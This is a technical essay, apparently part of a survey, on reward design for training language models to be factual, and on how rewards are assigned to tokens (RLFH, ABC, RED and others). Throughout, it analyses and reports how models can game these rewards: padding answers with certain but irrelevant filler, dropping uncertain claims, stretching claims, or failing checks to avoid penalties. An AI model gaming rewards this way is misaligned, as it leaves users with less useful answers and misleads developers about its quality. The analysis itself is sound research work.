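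These rules also differ on abstention. Under the +1/−3 rule, abstaining scores 0, which is better than giving an answer with a negative expected total. Precision is undefined for an answer without claims. If the designer sets it to 0, the best policy always makes at least one claim, however doubtful. A designer can instead give abstention its own score. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes KnowRL, a training method for short questions whose correctness reward is 2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If p is the probability of a right answer, answering has an expected reward of 3p − 1, so it beats declining only when p is above two thirds. The published KnowRL model abstains on most questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, which this reward favors because the model rarely knows the answers.

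### What filler does to the score

Suppose the model can also make ten claims that are certainly true but irrelevant, such as claims about the country where the person was born. Adding them to the three-claim answer raises supported/(claims + 1) from 2.65/4, or 0.66, to 12.65/14, or 0.90, but lowers the intended score by 10f.

Filler also displaces relevant claims, because a new claim raises the score only if its probability is higher than the current score. Ten filler claims alone score 10/11, or 0.909. Adding the claim at 0.95 raises that score, but adding those at 0.90 and 0.80 lowers it, so the model scores highest by leaving those two out. Twenty filler claims score 20/21, or 0.952, so the highest-scoring answer then contains no relevant claims.

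Under precision, an answer containing only filler that is certain to be true gets a perfect score. The +1/−3 rule gives ten points for the ten filler claims, compared with an expected 1.6 for the three relevant ones. Because this rule counts each claim separately, filler does not displace the relevant claims, but the model is encouraged to add as much of it as it can. Adding filler that is certain to be true leaves the score unchanged only under the all-or-nothing rule. No formula that uses truth verdicts alone can penalize filler without also penalizing relevant claims that are equally certain, so the designer needs a separate judgment of relevance.

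### A reward with terms for precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues designed their reward to prevent both short answers and irrelevant ones. If a response makes n claims, of which S are supported, it receives

S/(n + 1) + w_d · log(1 + S) + w_r · W

W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one written by a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights w_d and w_r set the importance of detail and relevance. A response in the wrong format receives −1.

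The first term discourages false claims, and the 1 in its denominator prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second term counters the incentive to be brief. Chen and colleagues note that a model can state one correct fact far more easily than fifty without a mistake, yet both answers have perfect precision. The logarithm makes each additional supported claim worth less than the one before. The third term is meant to prevent padding. In their extreme example, a model answers every question with the same Wikipedia article and scores well on both precision and detail.

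The answer about Leon Wildes was a milder case. It consisted mostly of facts about immigration law, so certain but irrelevant claims replaced relevant but uncertain ones, as in the filler arithmetic.

For the main experiment, they started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and had a larger model write 7,000 fact-seeking prompts. They used 3,000 of these to teach Llama to reason before answering. For each prompt, they sampled ten responses and used the most precise one as the example to imitate. They then trained on the other 4,000 prompts, sampling four responses per prompt, with a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They measured precision and the number of supported claims on six benchmarks, and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with one from the original model.

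Average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0 per answer. The trained model's answers won 54.4% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of better and worse answers, reached nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons.

The main model had a detail weight of zero, so the 23% increase in facts did not come from the term that rewards detail. Chen and colleagues also trained models with other weights:

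| Detail weight | Relevance weight | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the first term alone, the number of supported claims went up, even though Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision makes answers shorter. One reason is the 1 in the denominator of S/(n + 1). *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* points out that this score equals precision multiplied by n/(n + 1), so of two answers with the same precision, the one with more claims scores higher. But an answer with forty claims and 75% precision could gain less than 0.02 by adding claims at the same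 precision, however many it added. Adding facts that are easier to get right gains more, because it also raises precision. The win rate of 43.5% suggests that this happened, and Chen and colleagues read it as a sign that some of the facts were less relevant.

Adding the detail term further raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Inspection showed that the model was including more general statements that were correct but less relevant. Judged only on precision and detail, this model would have looked like the best one.

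The relevance term raised the win rate above 50%, and a detail weight of 0.01 then added about four more supported claims with a small loss in precision. A weight of 0.1 added many more claims, but the win rate dropped below 50% again. The detail term lowers the threshold for including each claim. In the five-claim example without the relevance term, three claims are still the best choice at a weight of 0.01, while a weight of 0.1 makes four slightly better, with an expected score of 0.793 against 0.791. The trained models changed in the same direction. The model with a weight of 0.1 made 21.4 more claims per answer than the one with no detail term, and about 71% of the extra claims were supported.

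The relevance bonus has a fixed size, so it cannot always prevent filler. At a weight of 0.1, losing the bonus lowers an answer's score by 0.1, but adding ten filler claims to the three-claim answer raises its score by 0.24. The best policy would still add the filler to such a short answer. Long answers gain less from filler. An answer with 29 of 40 claims supported would have to add 22 filler claims, all certain to be supported, to make up for the lost bonus. And since W compares whole answers, an answer with filler keeps the bonus as long as it still wins. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 36% of the biographies from a model trained with this reward contained supported but irrelevant claims, although that model had a tenth of the published training and did not reproduce the published gains.

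*Only Say What You Know* uses a version of the same reward as a baseline and reports a different result. Llama-3.1-8B's average precision on five benchmarks barely changed, from 62.9% to 63.0%, while the recall measure rose from 67.7% to 80.6%. On the hardest prompts in the Factory benchmark, precision fell from 58.9% to 50.1% as recall rose from 59.8% to 84.4%. The starting model, the training prompts and the evaluator all differed, so the two experiments don't contradict each other. But a reward that sums precision and detail can rise when either one improves, and a developer can't tell from the formula alone which will improve in a given run.

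### A fixed cost for every claim

In Chen and colleagues' reward, the threshold for a claim depends on the rest of the answer. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, avoid this by charging the same cost ε for every claim:

Σ (z_k − ε)

Here z_k is 1 if claim k is supported and 0 otherwise. They set ε to 0.6, so a supported claim adds 0.4 and an unsupported one subtracts 0.6. The best policy includes a relevant claim when the claim is more than 60% likely to be supported, regardless of the other claims. This reward equals the simple objective with λ = 1.5, multiplied by 0.4. In the five-claim example, the first three claims add an expected 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20, the fourth adds zero, and the fifth subtracts 0.20.

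Filler claims that are certain to be true would earn 0.4 each, so Liu and Wang add a relevance requirement. Automated judges check whether the response is relevant, whether its claims are verifiable, and whether they match the preceding reasoning. A response that fails any of these checks, or has the wrong format, receives −1 instead of the sum. This deters filler more strongly than a small bonus would, but the relevance judge also looks at the whole answer, so filler still earns 0.4 per claim in an answer that passes. The penalty can also be too small. A valid answer with four false claims and no true ones scores −2.4, so a model likely to do that badly would get a higher reward by failing a check.

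Their model writes its reasoning first, then a list of claims with a stated confidence for each. An earlier stage of training teaches it to match its confidence to how often it is right. To preserve this calibration, the final stage applies the reward only to the tokens that state the claims and masks the confidence tokens. Masking them does not lower the highest score the model can reach, because the confidence figures do not enter the sum. Masking the text that explains the confidence could be a drawback, because the model may decide in that text whether to make a claim, and that decision then receives no direct credit.

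Liu and Wang tested the full method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the end of training, 84.4% of its claims were supported on FactBench, 90.2% on LongFact and 65.9% on biographies. Chen and colleagues' model had reached 77.1%, 79.4% and 47.1%. The per-claim reward accounts for only 0.4 to 1.9 points of the difference, because the figures were already 82.5%, 89.8% and 64.7% before that stage. The system also drops claims with a stated confidence below 0.8 before it writes the final answer, a stricter threshold than the reward's.

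They also varied ε between 0 and 1 and measured recall on FactRBench, a benchmark with a list of reference claims for each question. A value of 0.6 gave the best trade-off between accuracy and recall, while 1.0 made the model conservative and reduced recall. The direction of this effect follows from the formula. At ε = 0 there is no penalty for a false claim, so the best policy makes every claim it can, while at ε = 1 there is no reward for a true claim, so the model can never gain by making one.

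In another experiment, Liu and Wang tried to train accuracy and confidence together by adding 1 − (z_k − q_k)² to each claim's reward, where q_k is the stated confidence. This extra term removes the threshold. If the model reports its true probability p, the term has an expected value of 1 − p(1 − p), which brings the claim's expected reward to 1 + p² − ε. With ε = 0.6, that is at least 0.4 for every claim, so a model could earn reward by listing statements it knew to be false, each with a confidence of zero. Subtracting the squared error without adding 1 would keep a threshold, since a claim known to be false would then lose 0.6. Liu and Wang report a different failure, in which about 95% of the stated confidences rose above 0.9. They attribute it partly to the growing share of correct claims during training, which makes high confidence a safe choice.

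### Checklists of what an answer should contain

A relevance judge rates the answer as a whole. A checklist specifies the facts a good answer should include, so the reward can measure recall directly. However, someone has to write a checklist for every training prompt.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) build the checklists from the model's own knowledge. Before training, they sample eight answers to each prompt from the base model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. They keep the supported claims and remove duplicates and unimportant ones, which leaves about 11 items per prompt for a 14-billion-parameter model. Because the checklist contains only facts that the base model has already produced, it can't teach the model new ones or show that an important one is missing.

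The reward has three factual parts. Recall is the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly. Checklist precision is the number of items stated correctly divided by the number stated correctly or incorrectly. The third part is the average truthfulness of all claims in the answer, estimated by a separate model trained on the verified claims. The best-performing weights were 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Smaller terms reward general quality and correct formatting, and a length penalty starts at 850 tokens and reaches −1 at 2,048.

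Under this design, the model needs less confidence to include a checklist fact than to include another claim. Suppose an answer has thirty claims with an average truthfulness of 0.9 and states eight of eleven checklist items, all correctly. A correct ninth item adds 0.023 through recall, and an incorrect one subtracts 0.028 through checklist precision. Including the effect on average truthfulness, attempting the item raises the expected score if the model is more than about 63% sure. A claim that isn't on the checklist raises the expected score only if its expected truthfulness exceeds the current average of 0.9. Filler that is certain to be true meets that standard, but each filler claim adds less than 0.002. Once the answer is longer than 850 tokens, a 20-token filler sentence incurs a length penalty of about 0.017, which outweighs that gain.

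Li, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with several sets of weights. The table shows results on LongWiki, where recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1. It also shows the share of LongFact answers that GPT-4.1 preferred to the untrained model's answers.

| Weights for recall, checklist precision and truthfulness | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
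|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.661 | 0.435 | |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

Average truthfulness is a form of precision, and training on it alone raised precision sharply but made the model give far fewer facts, as the five-claim example predicts. Training on the checklist alone left claims outside its scope unpenalized, and precision fell slightly below that of the untrained model. Combining the two improved both measures. The high win rates are weaker evidence, because the judge ranked answers partly on comprehensiveness, which favours longer ones. When training started from a model that had already learned to reason, a simpler reward that added the number of claims to FActScore came close to the checklist method, with an F1 score of 0.685 on LongFact compared with 0.692.

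*Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares rewards for training models to describe videos. On the DREAM-1K benchmark, training on precision alone gave a precision of 43.1 and a recall of 34.6, while training on recall alone gave a precision of 36.4 and a recall of 39.9. The full reward, which combines the two and also calibrates them, gave a precision of 48.2 and a recall of 36.3. Its precision was higher than that from training on precision alone, so the two aims do not always compete during training, even though they have different theoretical optima.

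Replies written by human customer support operators are another source of checklists. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) found that about a quarter of the factual claims in such replies lacked full support in the records available to the AI agent. An operator may have seen customer data that the agent cannot access, so an agent trained to repeat every claim would learn to state things it has no way of knowing. The researchers therefore compared rewards based on all operator claims with rewards based only on the verified ones.

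When the reward was built around precision, a judge flagged 24.8% of the agent's text answers for hallucinations, and 61.8% of its responses addressed what the customer needed. When it was built around coverage of verified operator claims, those figures rose to 76.7% and 86.8%. The verified claims were all true, but the reward did not discourage the agent from adding false ones. An F1 score combining precision with verified coverage gave 32.5% and 68.3%. Including unverified operator claims in the coverage part of that score raised the hallucination rate to 39.1%.

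They eventually replaced F1 with precision × (0.3 + 0.7 × coverage). F1 gives zero to a fully correct answer that covers none of the operator's claims, whereas the new formula gives it some credit. If the checklist has five items and each true claim in the five-claim example covers one of them, the expected scores for one to five claims are 0.42, 0.53, 0.61, 0.63 and 0.61, so the best answer makes four claims. Adding ten certain filler claims to the three-claim answer raises its score only from 0.61 to 0.66, because perfect precision cannot make up for missing coverage. Switching to this formula, with the other parts of the reward unchanged, reduced the hallucination rate from 17.2% to 12.3% and slightly increased the share of responses that met the customer's need.

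Stoianov and colleagues also tested their rewards against an outcome the company cared about, the share of conversations closed without a human operator. One version of the reward also encouraged answers that resembled the operators' standard replies. A judge preferred this version's answers to the final version's in 74.2% of the comparisons that were not ties, but in a nine-day trial with real customers it closed 78.6% of conversations without an operator, compared with 84.4% for the final version. Because a closed conversation may still leave the problem unsolved, the team also measured the share of customers who came back within 48 hours. In a later test against the company's existing chatbot, that share fell from 34.1% to 28.9%.

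## Placing the score on tokens

A scoring rule sets the value of a whole response, but a dense reward also requires choosing how to assign that value to tokens. Suppose a claim has n tokens and the rule gives it a value v, such as +1 if it is true and −3 if it is false. The designer could put v on every token of the claim, v/n on every token, or v on only the last token.

Putting a claim's score v on each of its tokens multiplies the claim's weight by its length. A true claim of 5 tokens earns 5 points, and the same claim stretched to 25 tokens earns 25. An answer with one true claim in 25 tokens and one false claim in 5 scores 25 − 15 = 10, although the designer values it at 1 − 3 = −2. The best policy under this reward stretches every claim to which it assigns more than a 75% probability of being true.

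The other two placements keep the response's total reward the same, so by the equal-sum test they have the same best policy as a single reward at the end. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves more generally that two tasks have the same optimal policies if they give the same total reward for every episode, however the rewards are spread over time. But training software updates the policy token by token, usually with the return-to-go, and those updates depend on where the rewards are placed.

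### The timing condition

In the exact gradient of the expected response total, the whole total R(y) multiplies the term for every token:

E[ R(y) · Σ_j ∇ log π(token j | text before it) ]

The return-to-go replaces R(y) with the rewards from token j onward, which reduces noise. Textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* justify this by causality, since an action cannot influence earlier rewards. *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (Siboni, 2026) derives the step by holding the text before token j constant and averaging the contribution of an earlier reward r_k, where k < j, over the tokens the policy might choose next. If r_k is the same whichever token comes next, it moves outside the average and its contribution is zero, as the potential's was under safe shaping. If r_k depends on token j, the return-to-go leaves out part of the gradient.

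A reward may be placed at position k only if the text up to and including token k determines it. In a game, this timing condition holds automatically because the environment gives each reward before the agent makes its next move. A claim checker usually runs after the response is complete, so the software can place the verdict at any position, including one before the token that caused it.

Suppose a ten-token claim is false because of the number at its ninth token, and the penalty is 1. The return-to-go at each token depends on the placement:

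| Placement | Total for the claim | Return-to-go at the first token | Return-to-go at the ninth token |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 on every token | −10 | −10 | −2 |
| −0.1 on every token | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| −1 on the last token | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Even spreading puts only 0.2 of the penalty on the false number and the other 0.8 on the eight harmless tokens before it. Last-token placement puts the whole penalty on the number.

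A penalty of 0.2 still favours the true number over the false one, but it may be too weak to outweigh other influences on the policy. With a KL penalty of strength β = 0.5 and a reference model that writes the two numbers equally often, the best policy writes the true number 1.5 times as often as the false one, compared with 7.4 times for a penalty of 1.

The mistake can also change what the model learns to say. Suppose the model is 40% sure of an exact figure. At the end of the response, a judge adds 0.5 for the exact figure or 0.2 for a vague but true wording such as "slightly". The expected penalty for the figure is 0.6, so the figure is worth 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 on average and the vague wording is better. But with even spreading, the ninth token's return includes only 0.12 of that expected penalty. Its expected return is 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38 for the figure and 0.2 for the vague wording, so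 the updates favour the figure. The first token's return includes the full penalty, so its expected return is −0.1 if the figure follows. The model therefore learns to leave the claim out, although a vague version would have earned 0.2.

Some methods credit each token only with its own reward. If the score is placed on the last token, the false number gets none of it. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the resulting bias, which is the expected contribution of the later rewards that these methods drop.

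### Verdicts that depend on later text

Last-token placement meets the timing condition only if nothing after the claim can change its verdict. Suppose a model writes "The company was founded in 1987. Correction: it was 1978." A checker that reads the whole answer might treat the first claim as withdrawn and score it 0 instead of −3. The correction then raises the response total by 3, but that gain is placed on the last token of the first sentence. The correction's tokens come later, so their return-to-go doesn't include the gain, and they get no credit for withdrawing the error. The same happens when a later sentence reinterprets a claim, for example by explaining that the preceding story is a legend.

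One solution is to score each claim on the text so far and, if the verdict later changes, add the difference in score at the point where it changes. The first sentence then gets −3, and the end of the correction gets +3. The rewards add up to the final verdict's score, and each depends only on text that already exists. A designer can also hold all rewards until the end of the response. Extra delay never breaks the timing condition, but it makes the updates noisier.

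Rewarding each supported claim at its last token can distort a precision objective even when no claim is ever corrected. Suppose an answer has four supported claims and the model considers adding a fifth that is 50% likely to be true. Adding it lowers the expected precision from 1 to 0.9. If each supported claim receives 1/N, where N is the number of claims in the finished answer, the fifth claim's expected reward is 0.5/5 = +0.1. The rewards for the first four claims shrink from 1/4 to 1/5 each, but the fifth claim's tokens aren't penalised for this loss. Optimising precision normally makes answers too short, but with this placement the updates favour adding any claim that has some chance of being true. Rewarding the change in precision at the end of each claim fixes the problem. The fifth claim then receives 0 if it is true and −0.2 if it is false, or −0.1 on average.

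### Discounting and length normalization

Training on text usually applies no discount, but adding one makes the total reward depend on the order of claims. With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 tokens away keeps only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of its value. Suppose an answer has a true claim worth +1 that ends at token 50 and a false one worth −3 that ends at token 300. Counted from the start of the answer, the discounted total is 0.61 − 0.15 = 0.46. If the claims change places, the total is −1.77. The designer values both versions at −2, but the discount gives the model a higher reward for putting its doubtful claims last.

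PPO usually has a second decay factor, often 0.95, which controls how far ahead it uses actual rewards before relying on the value model. At 0.95, an error in the value model's prediction 100 tokens later is weighted by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. This does no harm if the value model is accurate, because its prediction stands in for the distant rewards. Early in training it is inaccurate, so a reward at the end of a long answer has little effect on the first sentences. Rewards placed next to the claims affect the relevant tokens sooner.

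When GRPO uses one summed score, as in Liu and Wang, every token it updates receives the same advantage, so placement has no effect and GRPO cannot violate the timing condition. GRPO's version for rewards at each step does use positions, and it subtracts the group's average step reward from every reward before adding them up. If each claim is a step, this deducts the average once per claim. With rewards of +1 for a true claim and −3 for a false one, and an average of 0.2, a claim that is true with probability p increases the expected total only if 4p − 3 > 0.2, so the threshold rises from 75% to 80%.

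The original GRPO formula also divides each response's update by its number of tokens, which makes length matter again. An advantage of −1 has a weight of 0.01 on each token of a 100-token answer, but only 0.002 on each token of a 500-token answer. Without a baseline, training would maximize the score per token and favor a 100-token answer scoring 0.6 over a 400-token answer scoring 1. Subtracting the group's average largely prevents this, because the best answer in a group never has a negative advantage. But long answers below the average are still penalized less than short ones, and short answers above the average are rewarded more than long ones.

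Dividing every response by the same constant only rescales the whole gradient, like a change in the learning rate. Dr. GRPO, the variant that Chen and colleagues used for their factuality reward, divides by a constant maximum length. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) argues the opposite, that this division changes the optimal policy and that the weights 1/length preserve it because they sum to 1. The paper relies on the theorem from *RUDDER*, but that theorem concerns rewards, and these weights multiply each token's gradient directly. *ARCA* (2026), which also uses weights that sum to 1, correctly describes equal weights as a length-normalized version of the usual sum.

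### RLFH: a reward at the end of each statement

Wen and colleagues built the clearest example of last-token placement for factual claims, which they call Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH). The model in training also acts as the checker. It splits its answer into sentences, extracts the factual statements from each one, and compares every statement with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Each statement gets one of five labels, and each label has a value. For Llama-3.1-8B, the values are:

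| Label | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.2 |
| Correct but hedged | 0.1 |
| Vague (the evidence does not settle it) | −1.8 |
| Wrong but hedged | −2.0 |
| Wrong | −2.2 |

The prompt that the researchers published for this step offers only "correct", "vague" and "wrong", so it cannot produce the two hedged labels.

The model then rates how informative each statement is, from 5 for one that answers the question to 1 for one that is useless or irrelevant. A table converts the ratings, from 5 down to 1, to 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and −0.1. The truthfulness reward is the label's value times the absolute value of this number. Without the absolute value, a false and irrelevant statement would earn a positive reward, because its label value and its informativeness value are both negative.

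The longest common subsequence locates the statement's last token. It is the longest series of characters that appears in both the statement and its sentence in the same order, with gaps allowed. This matching can fail when the extractor rewords the sentence. For example, the extractor might turn "The mayor in 1990 was Smith" into "Smith was the mayor in 1990". The longest match could then end at "1990", before the model has written "Smith", so if Smith is the error, the name receives none of the penalty.

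Each sentence also earns a reward for informativeness:

1.2 × log(1 + max(−0.9, sum of the informativeness numbers in the sentence))

The researchers added the informativeness reward to stop the model from refusing most questions or giving very brief answers. It also greatly lowers how confident the model must be for making a statement to have a positive expected reward. For a statement that answers the question, the truthfulness reward is +0.24 if it is correct and −2.64 if it is wrong. With this reward alone, the model would need to be 92% confident. A sentence containing only that statement earns another 0.95 for informativeness whether or not the statement is true, which lowers the threshold to 59%.

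The logarithm makes each further statement in a sentence add less to the score, but this effect resets with each new sentence. Two such statements earn 1.47 for informativeness in one sentence and 1.89 in two. The formula therefore encourages short sentences and sets no limit on the length of the answer. It discourages irrelevant filler, since a true statement rated 1 scores −0.11 in a sentence of its own, but a true supplementary fact, rated 2, scores 0.68.

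The truth labels mostly meet the timing condition, because the checker judges each statement against the retrieved passages. The informativeness ratings may not meet it, because the model rates each statement with the whole answer as context. If a later sentence makes an earlier statement redundant and lowers its rating, the later sentence's tokens do not receive that reduction.

Wen and colleagues trained a model with PPO on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. They tested it on other HotpotQA questions and on two kinds of prompt it had not trained on, SQuADv2 questions and requests for biographies. The table gives the scores before and after training, with the average number of facts per answer. The score is the share of facts that a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, found supported.

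| Model and test | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Questions answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HotpotQA | 4.6 → 6.2 | 2.4 → 2.1 | 99% → 100% | 65.2% → 71.4% |
| Llama, SQuADv2 | 22.8 → 21.2 | 6.0 → 5.3 | 98% → 100% | 77.7% → 78.6% |
| Llama, biographies | 17.6 → 17.3 | 12.5 → 11.0 | 84% → 79% | 48.7% → 55.8% |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 9.1 → 7.3 | 4.8 → 3.7 | 93% → 90% | 63.4% → 65.1% |
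| Qwen, SQuADv2 | 21.1 → 17.3 | 4.8 → 3.6 | 97% → 96% | 81.3% → 83.0% |
| Qwen, biographies | 20.9 → 17.5 | 23.1 → 15.5 | 73% → 59% | 46.7% → 52.3% |

Every score rose, but only Llama on HotpotQA gave more correct facts than before. Qwen2.5-7B improved mainly by saying less. That is progress only if λ, the penalty for a false claim in the intended objective, is high enough. On biographies, Qwen gave 3.4 fewer correct facts and 7.6 fewer incorrect ones per answer, which is a net gain for any λ above 0.44. On HotpotQA λ must exceed 1.6, and on SQuADv2 about 3. But Qwen's label values imply a lower threshold for making a statement than Llama's, 43% for one that answers the question, so the best policy under its reward would not be especially cautious. A training run took less than an hour and a half on 16 GPUs, which may be too short to get close to that policy.

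The researchers also compared giving the feedback as one value for the whole response, at the end of each sentence, and at the end of each statement. The average scores over the three tests were, in that order, 65.1%, 65.5% and 66.8% for Qwen, and 64.7%, 66.9% and 68.6% for Llama. If the values for a response add up to the same total in all three versions, the versions have the same best policy, and the differences come from how well PPO learns from each. That would fit with PPO's difficulty in carrying a late reward back to early tokens. The differences are small, though, and one of the test sets had only 191 questions.

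*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retested five factuality methods, and none significantly outperformed the untrained model on a common benchmark. RLFH was not among the five, but the results are a reason for caution. One of the methods tested, FactAlign, scores individual sentences, as RLFH does. Its released model scored 2.7 points above its base model, but a version retrained without part of the original data ended 2.6 points below its starting point.

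### ABC: spreading a score by attention

Some methods divide a single score for the whole response among its tokens. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes one called Attention Based Credit (ABC), which uses the attention weights of the reward model, the network that scores the response. These weights determine how much each token contributes to the representation from which the network computes its score. ABC takes the weights from the last layer, rescales them to sum to 1 over the response, and gives each token its weight times the score. A designer can also leave part of the score at the last token.

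To prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged, Chan and colleagues write the token rewards as changes in a potential, which at each point equals the final score times the sum of the attention weights so far. But the score and the weights both depend on the finished response, so two responses that share their first 50 tokens will generally give those tokens two different values of this "potential". The proof avoids this problem by referring to the completion the policy would write from that point, but that completion is unique only if the policy always chooses its most probable token, whereas in training it samples at random.

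The best policy is still the same because the token rewards sum to the original score. This simpler argument also covers the case with no reward left at the end, where Chan and colleagues thought their guarantee no longer applied. However, the timing condition fails because the reward at an early token depends on what the model writes later, and PPO uses the return-to-go.

The violation can reverse a preference. Suppose two continuations of the same text lead to final scores of 1 and 0.6. The continuation's tokens have 20% of the attention in the better response and 50% in the worse one. Their returns-to-go are therefore 0.2 and 0.3, so the update favours the worse continuation. The other 0.8 of the better response's score was placed on tokens before the continuation.

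ABC nevertheless trained well in the original experiments. GPT-2, a small early language model, learned to write positive film reviews and matched the sparse reward's best result in fewer than half the steps. Its average reward during training was 8.32 with ABC, compared with 7.21 for the sparse reward and 6.60 for an even spread over all tokens. In summarization, the three were nearly equal. For a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the averages were 6.55 for ABC, 5.78 for the sparse reward and 6.44 for the even spread, and an automatic judge preferred the ABC model's answers to the sparse-reward model's 69% of the time. When the researchers forced GPT-2 to write longer reviews, many sparse-reward runs collapsed, while runs with dense rewards, including the even spread, stayed stable. Both ABC and the even spread break the timing condition, but in these tasks the added stability evidently mattered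 more than the bias.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) describes a more limited form of the same idea. It takes a separate score for each reasoning step and divides it among the step's tokens according to their measured influence on that score. A token's reward can then depend on later tokens in the same step, but not on later steps.

### RED: paying the change in the score

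Arjona-Medina and colleagues had warned in 2018 that rewards based on information from later in a sequence tend to have high variance. They preferred to predict the final result at every step and pay the difference between successive predictions. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, do this with an ordinary reward model. They score the text after every token, and each token's reward is

score(text including the token) − score(text before the token)

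The reward model processes tokens from left to right, so the score of a partial response cannot depend on later tokens, and the timing condition holds. The rewards sum to the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone. Since the prompt's score is the same for all responses to it, the best policy doesn't change, with or without a KL penalty.

The proof in the appendix to *RED* treats the method as potential-based shaping added to the original reward, but does not specify the potential's final value. The argument works if the potential is the score of the partial text and returns to zero after the last token. Adding this shaping to the original final score then gives exactly RED's rewards. The expected update, using full returns-to-go, is therefore the same as with a sparse reward, so RED can help only by reducing noise or by making the value model's task easier.

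The RED rule also works for claim checks. If the response score is a sum over claims, the score changes by v at each claim's last token, so placing v on that token already follows the RED rule. For precision, the rule gives the changes in running precision described above. For the all-or-nothing score, it gives −1 to the first false claim and 0 to later claims.

A reward model trained only on finished responses may give odd scores to half a sentence. The shaping argument implies that such errors add noise without changing the best policy. Li, Li and colleagues tested a similar case by adding random numbers to the token rewards and subtracting their sum at the last token. Even when the random numbers varied as much as the rewards, training with them gave better results than training with the sparse reward.

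On Nectar, a set of general chat prompts, the researchers trained Llama models with PPO and measured the average reward-model score. They ran ABC as well:

| Starting model | Before PPO | Sparse reward | ABC | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | −1.85 | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.51 | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 |

ABC did worse than the sparse reward, contrary to its inventors' results. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights don't reflect how much each token contributed to the score. The timing violation is another possible cause, but the experiment can't separate the two. In summarization, RED's advantage was much smaller. With Llama-3-8B, the score was 1.88 for the sparse reward and 1.99 for RED. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 79.0% of the time with the sparse reward and 78.5% with RED.

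One set of results is hard to reconcile with the theory. The researchers also used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. If RLOO compares the total reward for each response, the prompt's score cancels out and RED should make no difference. Yet in a test that combined a helpfulness score with a harm score, RED raised LLaMA-7B's helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 and reduced the share of safe answers from 44% to 37%. Either their version of RLOO used the token rewards separately, or results vary this much from run to run.

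## Setting token credit directly from claim labels

RED, ABC and RLFH give tokens rewards, which the training software then adds up. Other methods skip this sum and set each token's advantage directly from claim labels. In the simplest version, tokens in false claims get −1, tokens in true claims get +1, and all others get 0.

The shaping theorem does not apply to these methods because it compares policies by their expected total reward per response, and direct credit defines no total to maximize. A designer can therefore study where the method's updates lead, but not whether the method preserves the best policy.

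Many versions combine token labels with the ordinary whole-response advantage. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* adds each token's reward, weighted by α, to the GRPO advantage. α defaults to 1, and the paper recommends a smaller value when the model that scores the steps is less reliable. *FARCA* blends the token labels and the whole-response advantage according to the estimated reliability of each verdict. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) divides a solution into functions and compares each one with its counterparts in other solutions to the same problem. Its function rewards "need not sum to the total reward", but each includes a share of the credit for the final answer, so a function that passes its own checks still loses credit if the answer is wrong.

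### The blame that earlier words lose

Suppose a model answering from memory has a 40% chance of recalling a revenue figure correctly. It can write "revenue fell by" and then the figure, or it can write "revenue fell slightly", which is true. A false figure gets a reward of −1. With returns-to-go, "by" has an expected return of −0.6 and "slightly" has 0, so the model learns to choose the vaguer wording. With direct credit, the penalty falls only on the figure and "by" gets nothing, so the model keeps starting sentences that need a figure it can't reliably recall. It can still learn to write "fell by a small amount", but only because English allows a vague ending there.

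The same choice arises with KL penalties. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a penalty on the whole sequence counts each token's own divergence and that of every later token against it, while a token-level penalty counts only its own.

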